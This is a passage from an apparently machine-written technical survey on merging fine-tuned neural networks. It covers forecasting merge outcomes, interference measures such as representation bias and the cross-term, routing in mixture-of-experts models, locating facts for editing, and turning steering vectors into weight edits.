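Forecasting had the smaller role of choosing which pairs of changes to test. When Ji and colleagues ranked pairs only by how each change did separately on both tasks, 49.1% of trials improved both tasks. Favouring pairs whose weight changes had little overlap in their main directions raised this to 53.1%. Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in fine-tuned CLIP models, where more overlap in the main input directions predicted better merges. Ji and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends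 on the experimental set-up, so an engineer can't safely assume it will be the same in new models.

In *TwistedMerge*, Gong and Xu (2026) study networks whose neurons must be matched before merging. If one matches network A to B, B to C and C back to A, every neuron should return to its starting place. The cycle residual measures how far the matches depart from this. Gong and Xu first made four copies of a digit classifier with reordered neurons and introduced errors into one of the matches. Merges got worse as the residual grew, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

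The residual did not forecast damage in 120 collections of networks without planted faults. On settings left out of the fit, its R² was −0.21, which is worse than always guessing the average (an R² of 0). A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. The error in matching pairs of networks scored 0.39, and validation loss scored 0.51. The change in validation loss relative to an aligned merge scored 0.97, but it can be measured only after making and testing a merge.

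TwistedMerge can also label a case "uncertified", which means there isn't enough evidence that the mismatch between alignments has a particular mathematical structure. It then falls back on an ordinary or aligned merge. Certification doesn't guarantee that the merged model will work well.

### Which predictions work, and what do they cost?

When models differ a lot, it is fairly predictable whether merging them will raise or lower performance on a given task. The merged model usually does worse than that task's expert and better than the models trained for other tasks. When the possible gains are small, even the direction of the change is uncertain, as the failures after validation show.

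Researchers have had partial success in ranking merges. Zhou and colleagues could rank pairs of CLIP models moderately well, and Bolton and colleagues could usually pick the best of three methods for Cohere's language models. Neither result shows that anyone can accurately predict how large an effect will be. SimMerge predicts scores, but its published results cover its choices rather than the errors in those scores.

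Side effects remain outside these forecasts, because the predicted outcomes are all scores on the tasks that the engineer wants to combine or preserve.

Forecasting saves work only if it replaces more test merges than were needed to develop the predictor. The gradient measures need only a few examples from each task, but fitting their weights for one merging method took 171 test merges. SimMerge needed 240 pairs merged in three ways, or 720 tested models. Someone with a single pair can compare the three methods with three tests. Even if its forecasts took no computation, SimMerge would have to replace the tests for 240 pairs before it saved any work. It saves work sooner with four models, which can be merged in 24 orders with 27 sequences of methods, giving 648 possible merges.

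Briefly testing a merge is often better than forecasting its accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of the candidate merges have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing each one on 200 examples adds an error of at most about 3.5 points, so the results would explain about 89% of the variation. The best forecast for CLIP explained 49%. An engineer with fifty candidates should therefore probably build them all and test each one briefly. Forecasts are more useful when there are too many candidates to build and test. For example, a thousand fine-tuned models can form 499,500 pairs.

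## Does measuring the inside of a merged model explain why it fails?

When a merged model does badly, researchers often look for the cause in its activations. They usually assume that more measured interference means a worse merge, but they have no agreed definition of interference. *Model Merging* uses the word for any interaction between tasks that hinders merging, which makes the assumption true by definition and leaves open what to measure. Song and Zheng still recommend comparing the models' activations before a merge, citing Cao and colleagues' finding that distances between hidden states tracked collapse better than weight conflicts did.

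In the most detailed test of internal measurements, from August 2026, two of them ranked merging methods correctly when merges collapsed, while a third was misleading or uninformative. Removing the interaction between tasks did not reliably repair the collapsed merges.

Measuring activations inside merged networks has identified at least one fault that researchers could correct. When they average two networks whose neurons they have already matched, the activations vary much less than in the originals. For example, if two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only 70% of that variance. *REPAIR* (2022) rescales each neuron so that its statistics match those of the original networks, and this greatly reduced the loss barriers between many kinds of network.

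### Representation bias

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SurgeryV2*, measure how far a merged model's activations are from those of each single-task model. For a layer with d activations, one version of the measure is

b = average over the task's inputs of (|difference in activation 1| + … + |difference in activation d|) / d

Yang and colleagues call this representation bias, a term from their earlier paper, *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024). They measured it on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used. Plain averaging had the most bias and the lowest accuracy, and task arithmetic came next on both measures. AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients from unlabelled test images, had the least bias and the highest accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that representation bias is a key factor limiting merged models. However, with only three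 methods, the rankings by bias and accuracy would line up this way by chance one time in six.

The bias appeared in every layer and grew with depth. *FeatCal* (2026) similarly describes small mismatches that arise in each layer and pass on to the next, so its method corrects the layers from first to last.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For each task, they trained small add-on networks to move the merged model's activations towards those of the single-task model. With ViT-L/14 and task arithmetic, correcting the last layer raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 89.0%, and correcting every layer raised it to 92.8%. The single-task models averaged 94.2%. Some of the difference between the two corrections comes from the size of the add-ons, since a last-layer correction with as many parameters as the full one reached 91.1%.

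These gains are useful but weak evidence about why the merges lost accuracy. If the add-ons make the last layer's activations nearly identical to the single-task model's, the labels will be nearly identical too, whatever the original fault was. The add-ons also learn from unlabelled test images, and someone has to choose the right one for each input.

A merged model's activations can also differ from the single-task model's and still be useful. *MOMA* (2024) points out that researchers usually test a merged image model with a final layer fitted to the single-task model's activations, so a low score may reflect a mismatch with that layer rather than a lost ability. Just aligning the two sets of activations improved accuracy considerably. *SE-Merging* (2025) found that a merged model's activations still form separate clusters for different tasks, which also suggests that much of the task information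 survives.

### The cross-term

Representation bias combines two effects. If an engineer merges a code model with a safety model, the result differs from the code model partly because of what the safety vector does by itself, and partly because of any interaction between the two vectors. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, separates them by running the same prompt through four models: the base model, the base with each task vector alone, and the merge. At each layer, the cross-term is

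I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

where each h is the list of activations in one of the four models. Here is a made-up layer with two activations.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, h_0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| With task vector A, h_A | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| With task vector B, h_B | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Expected if the effects add, h_A + h_B − h_0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Merged model, h_AB | 1.7 | 2.5 |
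| Cross-term, I | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The merged model differs from model A by (0.2, 0.5), which is what representation bias would measure for task A. Most of that is task B's separate effect, (0, 0.6), and only (0.2, −0.1) is interaction. In general,

h_AB − h_A = (h_B − h_0) + I

If cross-task linearity held exactly, I would be zero in every layer.

The matching measure at the output comes from Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* They add up the separate changes that two task vectors make to the model's raw scores for the next token (a word or part of a word), and turn the total into predicted probabilities. They then calculate

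R = distance(merged model, additive prediction) / distance(merged model, base model)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Each distance is averaged over many prompts before the division. If R is zero, the two effects add exactly at the output.

R depends on the prompts as well as the tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that R was 6.0 percentage points higher for a merge of code and safety than for a merge of code and mathematics on code prompts, but the difference was only 0.1 points on mathematics prompts. The highest value on code prompts, 9.3%, came from merging two adapters trained on the same code task with different random seeds. Two versions of one skill should be unlikely to harm each other, so a high R need not mean a bad merge. But adding nearly the same change twice moves the model further in one direction, so some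 of that 9.3% may be ordinary curvature.

### Erasing the cross-term

Zhu worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and trained adapters for six tasks with three random seeds each. The main experiments merged the code and safety adapters and tested the merged model on code prompts. Zhu subtracted the cross-term from the merged model's activations at the last prompt token, at one of five layers at a time, then let the remaining layers run as usual. Averaged over the five layers, this removed about 19% of R.

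To test whether any change of that size would reduce R, Zhu also tried four others of equal length. One was random, one was the correct change for a different prompt, one used the right kind of calculation with the wrong task, and one used it with the wrong signs. All four increased R on average, so the reduction depends on the direction of the change.

The layer also matters. The model has 28 layers, and the table shows how much of the cross-term had returned by the end of the network.

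| Layer at which Zhu erased the cross-term | Size at the end, relative to no erasure |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

Erasing the cross-term at layers 3 and 8 had almost no effect on the output, because the later layers still contain both task vectors' weight changes and produce the cross-term again in almost exactly the same direction. Zhu had predicted that it would only partly regrow. Erasing it at layer 25 removed 56% of R, but for the merge of code and mathematics, it slightly increased R.

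Measurements like these are easy to get wrong because the cross-term is a small difference between four much larger quantities. Zhu first used 16-bit numbers, which language models normally run on, to estimate how much new cross-term each layer creates. Repeating the calculation with 32-bit numbers showed that 75 to 90% of that estimate was rounding error.

Making the output more additive did not improve it. Zhu had each single-task model write a short continuation of every prompt, then measured the probability the merged model assigned to that text before and after erasure. The probability barely changed in two seeds and fell slightly in the third, and 11 of 12 comparisons with the control changes contradicted the prediction that erasure would help more. However, merging only two tasks had done little damage, so erasure had little to repair.

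### Collapsed merges

Zhu ran a harder test on merges that had clearly failed. Adding all six task vectors with a coefficient of 1.5 lowered the average score on code questions to 0.42, from 0.91 for the code adapter alone. Erasing the whole cross-term at layer 25 left the score exactly the same in all three seeds, and erasing it at layers 14 or 20 lowered the average. Adding the cross-term a second time at layer 25 cut the score from 0.40 to zero in one seed, so changes at that layer can affect the answers. In a seven-billion-parameter model that Zhu damaged by adding three task vectors with a coefficient of 2, erasing the cross-term recovered at most 4% of the loss.

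These erasures applied only to the last token of the prompt, so the cross-term could return with every token the model wrote. Zhu therefore erased it from the six-task merge at every position in the prompt and the answer, at up to three late layers. One seed improved and the other two got worse. The merge remained badly damaged, with final scores between 0.25 and 0.39.

In that experiment, the six separate effects added up exactly at the chosen layers, and the model still failed. Zhu concludes that collapse comes from the change each task vector makes by itself, and that the cross-term only accompanies it. This is plausible, because a code question needs the code vector's effect but also gets those of five other vectors, each at one and a half times its trained strength. The small network (a + b)(x_1 + x_2) fails in the same way, even though it has no cross-term.

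The result therefore depends on what "interference" means. Broadly, task B interferes with task A whenever adding B's vector changes the model's behaviour on A. In the narrow sense, interference is only the difference between the vectors' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Zhu's experiments are evidence against narrow interference as the cause of collapse, but they suggest that broad interference causes most of the damage. If so, a merging method that makes the effects add up more exactly won't help much unless it also weakens each vector's effect on the other tasks.

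Zhu gives another argument, which is less convincing because it doesn't distinguish between the two possible causes. Lowering the coefficient restores performance, which fits the idea that the separate displacements cause the damage, but a lower coefficient also shrinks the cross-term.

The abstract's claim that erasure "repairs none of the collapse" is also a little too strong. Removing a quarter of the cross-term at every position raised the code score in all three seeds, though by only 0.01 in one. It also made the code adapter's own answers less probable. Erasing all of the cross-term at layer 8, which was outside the planned test, recovered almost a third of the loss in two seeds but made the other considerably worse. Zhu reports these results but has no explanation for them.

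### Which measurements rank merging methods correctly?

An engineer might still use an internal measurement to choose between merges, even if it doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Zhu merged the same six task vectors with four methods, again with a coefficient of 1.5, and compared the code scores with three measurements: R, representation bias, and the size of the cross-term inside the network relative to the merged model's total change from the base. "Trimming" means only the first of the three steps in TIES.

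| Method | Code score | Representation bias | Relative cross-term inside the network | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 31.2 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 38.1 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 2.37 | 0.68 |

In two of the last three columns, less interference goes with a better merge. TIES, the best method, has the lowest representation bias and the smallest relative cross-term, and ranking the four methods by either measure gives the right order. But TIES also has the highest R, so choosing the method with the lowest R would have ruled out the best merge.

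This reversal arises partly because Zhu calculated R with a separate additive prediction for each method. When all four methods shared one prediction, their values of R differed by at most 0.015, far too little to help choose between them. R was also less misleading in the seven-billion-parameter model, where Zhu scored the merges on school mathematics problems and programming tests. It ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine combinations of seed and coefficient, but not in the one where the merges had collapsed. Representation bias and the relative cross-term both gave the correct order there.

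One of the two informative measures is based on the cross-term. The size of the cross-term inside the network can evidently indicate a bad merge, even though removing the cross-term does not fix the merge.

The methods' order in the table may just reflect how far each one moves the weights, so measuring that distance might work as well as the internal measures. Trimming shortens a task vector, TIES usually shortens the merged change further, and DARE makes it about three times as long. Zhu compared the internal measures with the angles between task vectors, which did poorly, but not with their lengths. Four methods also have only 24 possible orders, so a correct ranking is weaker evidence than it may seem.

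Measuring representation bias can't replace a forecast, because an engineer has to build and run the merged model to get the activations. It is useful when the engineer has no good test for a task, because it requires prompts but no correct answers.

Zhu's evidence comes from three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one kind of adapter and three seeds per condition. With three seeds, all the results would match a predicted direction by chance one time in eight. In the larger model, only one of the three seeds met the planned definition of collapse, a loss of at least 25%. But Zhu fixed 81 predictions before collecting the data and reports the many that failed, so selective reporting is less of a concern than usual. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared.

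### How an instruction template can hide interference

The format of a prompt can change R as much as the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters on questions inside a standard instruction template, a fixed text that introduces each request. On plain public code prompts, R was 6.9 points higher for the merge of code and safety than for the merge of code and mathematics. When they put the same prompts inside the template, the difference fell to 0.3 points. They expected a chat format not used in training to reduce the difference too, but the difference rose to 12.5 points.

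The template hides the interaction by lowering R. R is the interaction divided by the distance between the merged model and the base, and the template increases that distance because the adapters have learned to respond to it. Zhu found that the distance rose from about 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink. With an interaction of 0.0025, for example, R would be 10% without the template and 0.8% with it.

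This happened only in merges of two tasks. With the template in place, Zhu measured an R of 0.003 for two tasks, 0.20 for four and 0.82 for six.

Zhu and colleagues advise testing merges on plain prompts, because a merge can look free of interference when tested in the training template. This is sensible if users will write plain prompts. But Zhu's later results weaken the warning, since a hidden interaction matters less if it has little to do with whether the merge works. Programming tests of the same two merges were also inconclusive. The merges differed by 4.1 points on one test, with an uncertainty range of −2.4 to 12.6, and by close to zero on the other.

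### What merged models encode

Another approach is to examine what information a merged model's activations contain. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) used five methods to merge the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics or code version. They tested the merged models on reasoning and knowledge questions. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic properties such as word structure and grammar from the last layer's activations, using more than 160 tests.

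The merged models mostly scored between their two parents on the questions, or below both. But their activations often contained more information about word structure and grammar than either parent's, especially in merges with the mathematics model. Correlations between these two kinds of information and the question scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, so the probes explained at most about a tenth of the variation in those scores.

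The two kinds of test did agree that averaging and SLERP did better than either TIES alone or DARE combined with TIES, though the gap was smaller in the probes. Zhu found the opposite for TIES, but Sigrist and Waldis merged two broadly trained models, while Zhu pushed six narrow adapters until the merge collapsed.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Grammar is also an odd thing to probe for in a model that has become worse at mathematics. A more relevant test would probe for the steps of a calculation and check whether they disappear when the merged model gets the answer wrong.

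### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and a component called a router picks a few for each token. Merging can change the router's choices. In *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics model and a code model of this kind and found that about half the choices differed from those in the original models. Putting an original model's router into the merged model restored much of the ability lost in merging. They concluded that merging breaks the routing, and designed a method, HARC, to bring the merged router's choices closer to the originals.

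Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, dispute that changed routing is enough to diagnose a merged model's failure. In six merges of three models, 27 to 54% of the router's choices of subnetworks changed. Most of these changes came from the activations that reached the router, not from the router itself. The new choices often made little difference, because the combined output of the chosen subnetworks pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with a cosine of 0.90 to 0.98. The amount of change in the routing was also no better than chance at predicting whether restoring the original choice would improve the model's next-token prediction.

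They then restored the original choices throughout a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 points, and no change was statistically clear. To check that their test could detect a real routing fault, they scrambled the routing in four layers of one model. Undoing the scrambling recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points. The test would have caught a large fault, but with 256 questions or fewer per merge, it could have missed a gain of one or two points. When Wang and colleagues applied HARC to twelve merges, average scores on eight standard tests changed by only −0.14 to +0.24 points.

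The two groups changed the merged model in different ways and used different tasks. Huang and colleagues inserted the original router, which made new choices from the merged model's activations, while Wang and colleagues replayed the choices the original model had made. Trying both changes on the same merges, with the same mathematics and programming tests, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

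## Does knowing which components do what lead to better edits?

Knowledge of a network's internals might help an engineer make a better edit, even if the engineer can't use it to explain why an earlier one failed. How much it helps depends on how well the engineer could have done without it. An edit guided by this knowledge may beat plain task arithmetic but do no better than a method that uses only the weights, or than the same edit applied to random components. Researchers report gains from several kinds of guided edit, but many of these gains shrink when the edit is compared with one of these alternatives.

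### Where a model holds a fact and where to edit it

Early work on editing facts assumed that one should find a fact inside the network and then change the weights there. Causal tracing is a way to find it. A researcher runs a language model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records all its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Random noise added to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but copies in the recorded activations from a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

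effect = (p with copied activations − p with noise) / (p normally − p with noise)

If copying the activations around layer 8 raised the probability to 46.2%, the effect there would be 0.5. A large effect means the activations at that point carry much of the information needed for the answer.

ROME, a method for editing facts, builds on these results. It makes a rank-one change, like an adapter with r = 1, to one weight matrix in one layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it edits layer 6 by default. That layer was chosen using tracing effects averaged over many facts, but the effects for individual facts often peak in other layers.

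Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They used ROME at each of nine layers to replace GPT-J's correct answers for 652 facts with false ones. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

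Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures at the last layer, leaving almost no other variation for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues also ran a fairer test with harder edits, which aimed to erase facts, strengthen them, or make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly. Besides ROME, they used a version of it that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to help. Adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The clearest benefit, about 3 points, came with the noisy prompts, where the edit closely resembles tracing and has little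 practical use.

The result also held for a second model, a second set of facts and another way of locating them. Tracing was no better at predicting side effects, such as whether an edit to a fact about Paris would also change the model's answer about Marseille.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers read. Suppose layers 6 to 10 together add 5 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 3 or layer 20 that adds 8 points to "Denver" changes the answer without altering the source of "Seattle". Tracing locates information during a normal run, but the engineer needs to know where an edit would be effective.

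Tracing did help in the design of ROME by drawing attention to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other words. So it helped to know how the model handles facts in general, but not where it holds a particular fact. The experiments covered only short English statements and two models of at most six billion parameters, so the findings might not hold for other kinds of behaviour.

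### Keeping the components that a task uses

For merging, the corresponding idea is to find the components that each task uses and discard the rest of its task vector. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, do this for attention heads and for the neurons in feed-forward layers. Both add their outputs to the running total, so one can measure how much each contributes. For a neuron, the score is

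contribution = average size of its activation × length of its output weights

A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and output weights of length 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Many attention heads are active on every task, so a head's score is its contribution on one task relative to its average over all tasks. A head that contributes 3 on code and 2 on average scores (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

CASS keeps the task vector's entries for the highest-scoring heads and neurons and sets the rest to zero, which returns the other components to their base weights. The engineer can then use any method to merge the filtered task vectors.

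Li and colleagues tested CASS with eight merging methods on 20 image tasks, eight language-classification tasks and four broader language skills. The table shows a selection of the results, including some for WUDI, which reduces interference by calculating iteratively on the weights. The Qwen figures are normalised scores.

| Merging method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | With CASS | RoBERTa | With CASS | Qwen2.5-1.5B | With CASS |
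| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 61.4% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 70.1% | 78.9% | 83.7% |
| TIES | 63.9% | 65.5% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 82.9% |
| DARE | 61.4% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| TSV-Merge | 73.7% | 74.9% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Iso-C | 71.6% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| WUDI | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 86.2% | 87.3% |

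CASS helped in every case shown, and its only loss in the whole comparison was 0.9 points, for Iso-C with a smaller Qwen model. But on CLIP, adding CASS to task arithmetic gains 3.9 points, while switching to TSV-Merge, which needs only the weights, gains 12.3. A more useful figure is how much CASS adds to the best method available without it, which was between 0.3 and 1.2 points over the five models that Li and colleagues tested.

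Filtering also shortens each task vector, which could improve a merge regardless of which components are removed. To check this, Li and colleagues removed the same number of components at random. This did not reliably improve task arithmetic, and on RoBERTa it made the merge worse, so the choice of components matters. A more demanding control would choose the heads and neurons whose weights changed most in fine-tuning. This would show whether the activations provide information about the components that the weights don't.

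There was also some evidence on side effects. After a merge of twelve image tasks, CASS raised accuracy on eight tasks outside the merge from 57.0% to 58.8% for ViT-B/32. Scores on a general knowledge test rose by 0.3 and 1.4 points for the Qwen models.

CASS needs only eight unlabelled examples per task and a few seconds on one GPU, and using up to 1,024 examples changed accuracy by less than half a point. But the filter removes some of the skill along with noise. The separate RoBERTa models averaged 85.9% before filtering and 79.3% after it.

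Li and colleagues attribute the gains to different tasks using different neurons. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared the most active fifth of the neurons for each of the four skills. The Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was close to zero. This looks like the task-feature specialisation that Liu and colleagues proposed. However, two random fifths would have a similarity of only 0.11, so most of the low overlap would occur by chance. An active neuron may also have little effect on the answer. CASS uses knowledge of which components are active, which is a small part of mechanistic understanding, but it doesn't identify what any neuron does.

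### Merging in the features of a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons can be poor units for this kind of filtering, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to separate these features. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of numbers as a weighted sum of a few of them, such as 3.0 × pattern 12 + 1.5 × pattern 407. Interpretability researchers usually train these autoencoders on activations, then look at which inputs trigger each pattern to work out what it represents.

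In *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on task vectors, so the patterns they learned are recurring patterns of weight change. To merge two tasks, they compare how the tasks use each pattern, then average the two strengths if the uses are similar and add them if not. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.7 if averaged and 1.4 if added. The autoencoder then turns the result back into weights. The cutoff for "similar" is a cosine of only 0.0001, so almost any agreement in direction leads to averaging.

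Because this is slow, Zhang and colleagues apply it to only 16 of 197 layers and merge the others by plain addition. To choose the 16, they make small random changes to each layer and measure the effect on each task's loss.

With three experts built on Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder merge averaged 68.5% on tests of mathematics, code and instruction following, compared with 67.7% for task arithmetic, the best of eight baselines. With four experts built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it averaged 36.5%, compared with 33.7% for the best baseline. That second average includes four scores for general knowledge but only one each for mathematics, code and safety. If each skill counts equally, the autoencoder merge averages 41.2% and the best baseline, now TIES, averages 40.1%, which cuts the lead from 2.8 points to about 1.

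A controlled test gives little reason to credit the autoencoder itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the same layers and merging procedure but replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which re-expresses the task vectors along random directions. The average over three tests was 31.56% with the autoencoder and 31.01% with the random projection. That 0.55-point gap could easily be chance, since repeated autoencoder runs with the same main settings, on what appear to be the same tests, averaged 30.61% with a standard deviation of 0.99 points.

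The choice of layers mattered more. Selecting them by the loss gave 31.56%, while selecting them at random gave 27.64%, mostly because the randomly selected layers made the merged model worse at code. This result helps locate where the network is sensitive, but it comes from testing the model's behaviour and doesn't require knowing what the layers do.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the autoencoder separates the tasks, but the low overlap they cite mostly follows from how few patterns it uses. The Jaccard similarity between the patterns used for different tasks fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The autoencoder uses only 8.3% of its patterns at a time, and two random selections of that size would have a similarity of 0.04.

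Ranking the layers took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor, and each autoencoder took about 6. Processing all 16 layers one after another would take about an hour and three quarters, while task arithmetic takes almost no computation. The autoencoders are borrowed from mechanistic interpretability, where they are meant to help people understand a model, but this method works without anyone interpreting the patterns, and Zhang and colleagues don't assign meanings to them.

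### Training only chosen weights

An engineer who controls the fine-tuning can restrict which weights change. This requires training and doesn't help with models that are already fine-tuned, but it can produce task vectors that merge better.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, introduced TaLoS, which trains only the weights that have the least effect on the model's output. In the linear regime, changing a weight moves the output by the size of the change times the weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient on a picture of a car is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another. Changing the first weight by 0.05 moves the output by 0.5, while the same change to the second moves it by 0.005. Training only weights like the second should interfere less with the model's output on cars, and if enough of them change, their small effects can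 still add up to a new skill.

This requires the same weights to be insensitive on every task, because an engineer may have data for only one. Iurada and colleagues used one task's data to find the least sensitive tenth of the weights and set them to zero. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on the other tasks too. The sets of weights found from different tasks overlapped by over 70% in CLIP ViT-B/32, but by only 30 to 50% in T5-small.

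The table compares the accuracy of merged models on the usual eight image tasks. LoTA also trains a small share of the weights but picks the ones specific to the task.

| Weights that training changes | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 71.3% | 72.9% | 86.1% |
| All, in linearised form | 76.7% | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| Specific to the task (LoTA) | 64.9% | 79.1% | 87.7% |
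| Least sensitive (TaLoS) | 79.7% | 82.6% | 88.4% |

The comparison with LoTA is especially useful because both methods train few weights. LoTA trains the weights that matter for a task, while TaLoS trains weights that matter little. In ViT-B/32, TaLoS gave the best merge and LoTA the worst. In ViT-L/14, the difference between them shrank to less than a point, and LoTA also beat ordinary fine-tuning. TaLoS was better at subtraction too. In ViT-B/32, it reduced accuracy on the target task to 11.0%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, at about the same ImageNet accuracy.

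TaLoS loses some single-task accuracy in the smallest model, ViT-B/32, where the separate models averaged an estimated 88%, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it trains faster. For ViT-L/14, training took 12 minutes per task, including one minute to choose the weights, compared with 41 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 55 for linearised training. Combining TaLoS with the sign election from TIES made the merged models worse, by 1.5 points in ViT-B/32 and 10.5 in T5-small, so conflicting signs were evidently not what limited these merges.

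Most of the weights TaLoS chose were in the attention matrices that determine which positions a head attends to. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) had used a simpler rule in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, training all the main attention matrices and freezing everything else. Their merged ViT-B/32 model scored 78.4%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 76.3% for linearised training. Their merged language model averaged 85.3% across seven tasks, compared with 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training a language model this way took about 10 minutes instead of 18.

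The two papers' baselines differ slightly, so the figures here are each method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods gained 8.4 points in ViT-B/32. TaLoS gained more in ViT-B/16 (9.8 points against 5.7) but less in ViT-L/14 (2.3 against 3.5). Measuring the sensitivity of every weight therefore had no consistent advantage over a rule that requires no measurement.

Jin and colleagues credit their gain to the attention layers, which they found to behave more linearly than the whole network, but their own control experiment casts doubt on this. When they trained the feed-forward weights as well, the merged model still scored 76.5%, and when they added the bias terms too, it scored 77.8%. Training nearly everything in the main layers kept 7.8 points of the 8.4-point gain. Most of the gain must therefore come from some other difference from ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps freezing the few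 remaining weights, such as those that first process the image.

The training version of CASS makes nearly the opposite choice to TaLoS. It finds the heads and neurons that are most active on a task in the base model and trains only those. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the normalised score of a TIES merge from 80.3% to 86.7%. The results don't contradict each other, since Li and colleagues used different models and measured activity instead of sensitivity. But because training either the parts a task uses most or the weights that hardly matter to it can improve merging, the success of one rule is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

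### From activation directions to weight edits

Another way to change a model's behaviour is activation steering, which adds a steering vector to the model's activations every time it runs. To get a vector that makes a model more truthful, a researcher can average its activations over truthful answers and subtract the average over untruthful ones. Steering leaves the weights unchanged but affects every component that takes the altered activations as input.

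Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to edit the weights of individual heads and neurons. For each component, they compare its average output with the steering vector v from the same layer. The cosine g between them is positive if the component usually pushes the model towards truthfulness and negative if it pushes the other way. Each component then gets the rank-one edit

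ΔW = λ · v kᵀ

with v and k scaled to length 1. The direction k restricts the edit mainly to inputs on which the component already affects truthfulness. The coefficient λ has the same sign as g, and is zero if g is too small. With a cutoff of 0.2 and a scale of 2, for example, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, while one with g = 0.1 stays as it was. The calculation needs no training, and the edited model runs at normal speed.

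Sun and colleagues report that, at the same level of general performance, Steer2Edit beat the best activation-steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. These gains are large, but Steer2Edit differs from activation steering in two ways, since it selects components and also edits weights instead of activations. Isolating the value of knowing which components do what would require comparing Steer2Edit with a weight edit that has the same direction and total size but is spread evenly over all components.

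Task arithmetic can target the same kind of trait without locating any components. Take sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. An engineer could fine-tune one copy of a model on candid answers and another on sycophantic ones, then compute

θ_new = θ_0 + λ(τ_candid − τ_sycophantic)

The subtraction should cancel much of what the two sets of answers have in common, such as their subject and format. It requires two training runs, while Steer2Edit requires the model's activations and a way to sort its answers. Steer2Edit's gains over activation steering don't show whether it works better than subtraction. A fair test would give both methods the same example answers, tune them so that they reduce general ability equally, and then measure the trait on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

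### When the edit remains but the behaviour returns

Developers often train a model further after editing it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether edits based on steering vectors survive this training. One of their edits made five chat models give shorter answers. They found a direction for brevity by comparing prompts that ask for brief and long answers, and changed the weights to strengthen the models' activations along that direction. They then trained every weight on ordinary data not chosen to oppose the edit, using either example answers or reinforcement learning.

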